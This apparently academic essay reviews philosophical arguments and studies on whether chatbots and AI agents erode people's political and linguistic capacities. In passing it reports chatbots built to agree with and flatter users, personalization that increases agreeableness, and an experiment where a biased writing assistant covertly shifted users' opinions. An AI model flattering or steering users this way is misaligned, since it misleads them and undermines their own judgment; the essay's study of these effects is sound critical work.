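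Longo and Kudina describe what happens next in four movements, based on Kudina's figure-of-eight model. At first the portrait pleases the user, who feels recognized. Then she notices that part of it is wrong or empty. The blogger Adam Chandler found his description right in tone but oddly generic, and the journalist Eric Hal Schwartz, who had requested an image of his life, had to explain that he was a writer, not a photographer. To correct the chatbot, people have to work out what they would say instead.

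In the third movement they show the portrait to others. On a Reddit thread where people compared their descriptions, one user joked that "empathetic, thoughtful, occasionally self-critical" described basically everyone on Reddit. Finally, the exchange becomes a habit. Users learn how to phrase their requests and what tone to expect, and developers retrain the models, so both user and model have changed a little by the next conversation.

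The Reddit joke is the chapter's best evidence for a political reading. A person who receives a flattering description has to compare it with other people's to find out that thousands of them received the same one. She can then ask why a machine describes a good person as empathetic, thoughtful and slightly hard on herself. Longo and Kudina argue that such exchanges help set the standards by which people judge one another's worth.

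The evidence for the rest is thin. It consists of a few blog posts and press articles, the Reddit thread, and some published studies, including a researcher's account of her own writing with GPT-4 and a study of poetry sessions with ChatGPT. These sources can show that the movements are possible but not how common they are, because nearly all these people published something about their experience or discussed it in a group. Longo and Kudina couldn't have read about anyone who asked for a portrait, enjoyed it and never wrote about it. The journalists also had a professional reason to find fault and to share the result. The evidence is weakest for the fourth movement, since a habit takes time to form and most of these sources describe a single occasion.

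### Where the chapter and the warning pull apart

Longo and Kudina do not cite the 2024 paper, so they do not explain how the two papers fit together. They criticize scholars who treat users as largely passive victims of algorithms, including Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who fear that handing everyday judgments to AI will erode people's ability to deliberate. This is very close to what Kudina and de Boer call de-skilling. Kudina and de Boer could say that they leave room for resistance, which is why they end with frank speech. But they start from a capacity under threat, whereas Longo and Kudina start from people who already use that capacity when they argue with ChatGPT about who they are.

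The two positions are closer on what algorithms do by default. Longo and Kudina accept that algorithms reinforce people's existing habits and preferences, reduce the plurality of perspectives and leave less time for reflection. This is a large concession for anyone who follows Arendt, because a spectator needs to imagine several points of view and will find that difficult if she rarely meets them. The identical essays at Macquarie and the interchangeable portraits on Reddit are small examples of this loss of plurality. It is encouraging that the Reddit users noticed the sameness and laughed at it, but they noticed it by talking to one another rather than to a chatbot.

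Longo and Kudina advise designers to build in "productive friction", meaning interfaces that help people revise and contest what they receive and look for alternatives, instead of offering only comfort and fluency. A chatbot asked for a portrait could give three descriptions that disagree and show which old messages each one rests on. Until now, much of the friction has been unplanned and has come from errors. The journalist had to explain himself because ChatGPT got his profession wrong, and Kudina's students learned to check references because some of them did not exist. As errors become rarer, designers who want people to stop and think will have to give them another reason to.

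Companies have a motive to build chatbots that agree with their users, since people like to hear that they are right. Personalization features may make this worse. According to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, the researchers found no earlier studies of how flattery and agreement develop over long use, which a chatbot needs to form a portrait of its user from past conversations. Kudina has taken up the problem in a lecture called "AI that aims to please". The announcement, University of Humanistic Studies' *Techtalk #7 with Olya Kudina*, raises the question of what happens to people's expectations of each other, and to democracy, when LLMs always agree with them. Someone used to constant agreement may think that a neighbour who objects at a public meeting is just being rude.

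## How have other scholars answered, and what does the evidence show?

Nobody appears to have published a critique or defence of Kudina and de Boer's warning, or a study designed to test it, though other authors may have cited it in passing. In *The transformation of epistemic agency and governance in higher education*, Lindebaum and colleagues (2025) argue that people who use LLMs for research and education stop creating knowledge and become "epistemic consumers". They come closest to taking up Kudina and de Boer's work, but the definition of mediation they quote is from a paper the pair wrote with Jonne Hoek in 2018, years before ChatGPT.

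Nobody has challenged Kudina and de Boer in print on the weak points of their argument, though the lack of response isn't evidence against it. Several other philosophers have worked on the same question independently, some before the paper came out. Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés (2026) published *Algorithms, language, and poetry* in the same journal fifteen months after Kudina and de Boer's paper, and neither their reference list nor Monti's includes it.

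### Authorship and human control

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, agree that language is more than a tool, but they call the worry that ChatGPT takes authorship away from people misguided, which is awkward for Kudina and de Boer. They discuss three reactions to ChatGPT. Some people, such as Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said it was nothing revolutionary, others feared deception, and a third group saw signs of real intelligence. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think all three groups assume that speakers control their language. In their view, language also shapes what people think, so no author ever had full control of a text. They propose to regard humans, language and technology as co-authors.

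If they are right, the resident who writes her own letter about the bus is also using phrases she inherited and a form she learned at school. So the complaint that a chatbot's words replace hers has to be about degree. A difference of degree seems enough for Kudina and de Boer, because spending an evening writing is very different from typing two facts into a box. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel even expect people who draft with ChatGPT to think about prompts instead of thinking as they write, and to see themselves differently as writers, though they don't call this a loss. But a council with questions about a letter can put them to only one of its three co-authors.

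In *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024) criticize the computational linguist Emily Bender's view that LLMs handle the form of language without its meaning, because meaning depends on what a speaker intends to communicate. Bender warns that people who treat a program's output as human speech may come to deny the humanity of other people. Celis Bueno and Markelj reply that critics like Bender treat humans as self-contained and their tools as passive. They think the capacity to act lies in the connections between users, developers, moderators, data, servers and electricity, and that users and machines shape each other.

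This objection only partly applies to Kudina and de Boer, who, as philosophers of mediation, already deny that people are self-contained or that tools are passive. But to explain what people stand to lose, the political paper relies on Arendt, who reserves speech and action for human beings. If agency belongs to the whole network, it is hard to say who has been de-skilled. Celis Bueno and Markelj see a related danger in their own approach. They write that a critique blurring the boundary between people and machines must still account for unequal power, or it may become complicit in a project of total control.

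They therefore ask who profits from connecting people to machines. In the case of the bus letter, the question is what a chatbot company gains when a resident turns to its chatbot instead of to the neighbours. Kudina and de Boer's argument would be stronger if it answered this, since a company that earns money from the habit has a reason to encourage it.

### Machines in political space

Ohly starts from the same book by Arendt and argues that an LLM cannot act politically, because it can't share an opinion with others or grant them freedom. He adds that it has no self to reveal, since one model serves many users at once and takes on a different profile for each. Part of his evidence is weak. He cites ChatGPT's tendency to summarize both sides of a question, but its makers chose that behavior, and a user can often get a one-sided answer by asking for one.

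He mainly fears that institutions will treat AI as though it could act. He imagines a state that abolishes elections because a program predicts what citizens will want, and an office that uses ChatGPT both to reject applications and to process the appeals. He would object even if the predictions were accurate. He argues that political freedom consists in people letting one another decide, even when they will regret the decision in a few months.

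The technique for the first case already exists. Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, trained LLMs on Brazilians' choices among policies from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. The models predicted people's other choices better than assuming that voters support every proposal of the candidate closest to them. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of citizens also gave a better estimate of what the whole population wanted. Gudino and colleagues recommend a milder use of the technique, to supplement data on preferences. Ohly would accept an opinion poll, but he would object once the estimate began to replace the vote.

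The harm Ohly describes can occur without any loss of skill. A resident may argue brilliantly at Thursday's meeting and find that the council has already calculated her view. Institutions can therefore damage politics through functionalization, and practice in frank speech won't repair that damage. Ohly's own remedy is severe. He wants people to use sparingly any channel where they can't tell whether they are dealing with a person, and he even classes reading in the digital age as a kind of production. He treats face-to-face conversation as the standard for all other channels. By that standard the resident's handwritten letter is already second best, which would be hard on anyone who can't leave home to attend a meeting.

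### The words people think with

Monti's worry concerns how people work out what they need before they write to the council. He follows Habermas, who holds that people do this by talking to others who can challenge the words they use for their needs. Monti adds Charles Taylor's idea of "strong evaluation", in which people step back from a desire and judge it admirable or contemptible, which requires a shared vocabulary. A chatbot can supply that vocabulary fluently, but if its developers have banned a word, it can't dispute the ban.

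Monti fears what he calls linguistic value capture. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" for cases where a simple, official version of a value replaces a person's own richer one, as when somebody starts walking for their health and ends up caring mainly about their step count. Monti thinks chatbots could do this without simplifying anything, because they adapt their wording to each user. Since companies and governments can steer that wording without answering to users, he also sees a risk of domination, which Philip Pettit defines as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices.

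On this account, the resident might come to think of her Sundays with her sister as a matter of "access to services". More practice in writing would not help, because she could then write every line herself and still be using borrowed terms. The difficulty is that Monti himself cites research showing that the values LLMs express are erratic and vary with the language and the prompt. Such influence may be arbitrary, but it would have to push many people in the same direction for a long time to capture a community's values. His argument is therefore strongest where somebody steers the model on purpose.

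Experiments show that such steering can work, at least briefly. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about social issues in two experiments, some of them with an assistant whose suggested completions favoured one side. The attitudes of writers who used it shifted towards that side. Most didn't notice the bias, and warning them did not prevent the shift. Although the experiments measured opinions on particular issues rather than the vocabulary in which people form opinions, they show that a writing aid can influence someone who believes she is only accepting help with a sentence.

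Bas de Boer reached a similar concern through Nietzsche. In *Negotiating becoming* (2024), Simon Fischer and de Boer argue that LLMs carry beliefs and values which people may adopt without thinking. They describe the encounter between a person and a model as a power struggle, or negotiation, in which the person is still becoming who they are. People can't easily negotiate with a model whose values they can't see, and if many people give way to the same few models, their beliefs will grow more alike. This critique is about how people form themselves, so it doesn't depend on Arendt's idea of a public realm. It fits the part of the political paper that draws on Foucault, which is concerned with people losing the ability to refuse. It is less compatible with Longo and Kudina's view that people can judge and contest an algorithm politically while its workings stay hidden.

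Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés come closest to the idea of functionalization. They start from a 1962 lecture in which Martin Heidegger complained that cybernetics, the science of control and communication, treated language as a channel for information. They think his complaint still holds for LLMs, even though these work by statistics instead of explicit rules, because training still treats language as a pattern to improve against a numerical target. They see a risk that people will come to regard their own speech as a stock of signals. They also borrow Emmanuel Levinas's distinction between what somebody says and the act of addressing another person. Someone who talks mostly with a system optimized for engagement may lose the sense of being addressed by anybody.

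This supports Kudina and de Boer's claim that LLMs encourage people to treat language as a tool, and it suggests another way this could happen. People here change their idea of what language is, which they could do without losing the abilities that the political paper says people lose. Someone could change in this way and still be an excellent debater. Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés say that their work is conceptual and includes no study of users. A changed idea of language would also be harder to measure than a lost skill.

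In *Can AI become our Socrates?*, Han independently takes up Foucault's idea of parrhesia, or frank speech, and contrasts it with how chatbots talk. According to Han, training on human ratings makes chatbots put users' preferences first, always stay polite and avoid sensitive subjects such as politics and religion. This is another reason to doubt that a chatbot could teach frankness by example.

### Does help from AI weaken people's own abilities?

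The simplest way to test for de-skilling is to let people work with AI, take it away and see how they do. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a program much like ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers' help, instead of answers, and some without AI. Students with the ordinary version did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. Students with the version that gave hints did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

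This is good evidence for the mechanism that Kudina and de Boer's argument seems to depend on, in which people who get finished work from a machine miss out on the practice of doing it themselves. It also shows that the harm depends on design, as a philosopher of mediation would expect. But the students failed to learn something new, whereas de-skilling means losing a skill one already had. Solving equations also doesn't involve responding to other people, so the study provides little evidence about political capacity.

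Jacobin warns political movements about "cognitive debt", which is also the central term of a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. In the first session, 15 of its 18 members had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which the ChatGPT and unaided groups swapped methods, and that is too few to show a lasting effect. Less brain activity is also not harmful in itself. The result about quotation is more relevant to politics, because a resident who can't remember what her letter says will struggle when a councillor questions her about it.

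Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for writing. They randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with an AI tool or alone, then tested everyone without it. Those who had practised with AI improved more, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, although they put in less effort. In a further experiment, people who saw an AI-written example but could not edit it did just as well, apparently because they learned by studying a good example.

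The experiment is a problem for anyone who expects AI to make people worse at writing in general. It is less of a problem for Kudina and de Boer, because a cover letter is meant to get a result, and applicants who imitate a polished example become better at getting it. The experiment could even illustrate functionalization. It doesn't show whether the participants became better or worse at working out what they think.

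AI may already be changing how people talk. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examines whether words that chatbots use often, such as "delve", are spreading only because people paste them in, or because people have begun to choose them. The researchers compared unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts, about 22 million words, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Words associated with LLMs became moderately more common, while comparable synonyms showed no consistent change. The study can't establish that chatbots caused the increase, and people on technology podcasts probably use them more than most. Saying "delve" also doesn't mean that a speaker has lost any political ability. But the finding makes it more plausible that people carry habits picked up from a program into conversations with each other, which was still an open question with smart speakers.

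### AI in deliberation

Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 1,574 Americans that, unlike these studies, asked people to deal with somebody who disagreed with them. They paired people with opposing views on gun regulation for an online chat. In some pairs, an LLM suggested more polite or more understanding versions of one partner's messages before they were sent, and people accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. The suggestions improved the reported quality of the conversations and made people more willing to grant their opponents a say, but didn't change their views on guns.

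This is the best result for the hopeful side, since respect for an opponent is a political capacity on almost any account. However, the researchers measured respect right after the chat and did not test whether anyone later argued more considerately without help. An Arendtian would also want to know whom the other partner had met, because the program may have written the sentence that made that partner feel understood.

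Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" gives AI a larger role. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested it in Britain in a project with 5,734 participants. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and an LLM drafted a group statement, then revised it after they criticized it. Participants preferred the LLM's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the members wrote to the machine, not to one another. They practised stating and criticizing a view, which has some value, but they didn't have to persuade anybody.

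Connor studied Polis, a program that lets people submit comments of up to 140 characters and vote on other people's comments, but not reply to them. Polis groups the participants by their votes and lists the comments that each group supports most. It uses ordinary statistics, and its developers have been experimenting with adding LLMs. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam, told Connor that the association gave up on Polis after one trial. The program had reported consensus among comments that seemed unrelated to the organizers.

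One disappointed organizer doesn't prove that the method fails, and Taiwan's government has used Polis often. Connor also didn't study how the tool affects participants. But her distinction between reaching consensus through discussion and computing it still helps interpret DeepMind's figures, which show that people can endorse the same text. Kudina and de Boer are concerned with whether people can act together, and to do that, members of a group would at least have to know whom they had agreed with.

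### Personal agents

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes agents as systems in which an LLM is the "executive center" that decides which steps to take and which other programs to use. Such an agent can send a message as well as write it, so Kudina and de Boer's argument applies to it more strongly than to a chatbot. The resident who used a chatbot still had to hear about the closure, decide to object and sign the letter. An agent with a standing instruction to look after her interests could find the notice, write to the council and tell her afterwards that the bus will keep running. If the council also used an agent to reply, the two sides could settle the matter without anyone having spoken. The effect depends largely on which tasks she hands over, because an agent that books a hall and invites the neighbours leaves the talking to her and may make it easier. The experiments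 on writing and deliberation don't show how people will divide tasks with agents, since their participants still chose what to write or accept.
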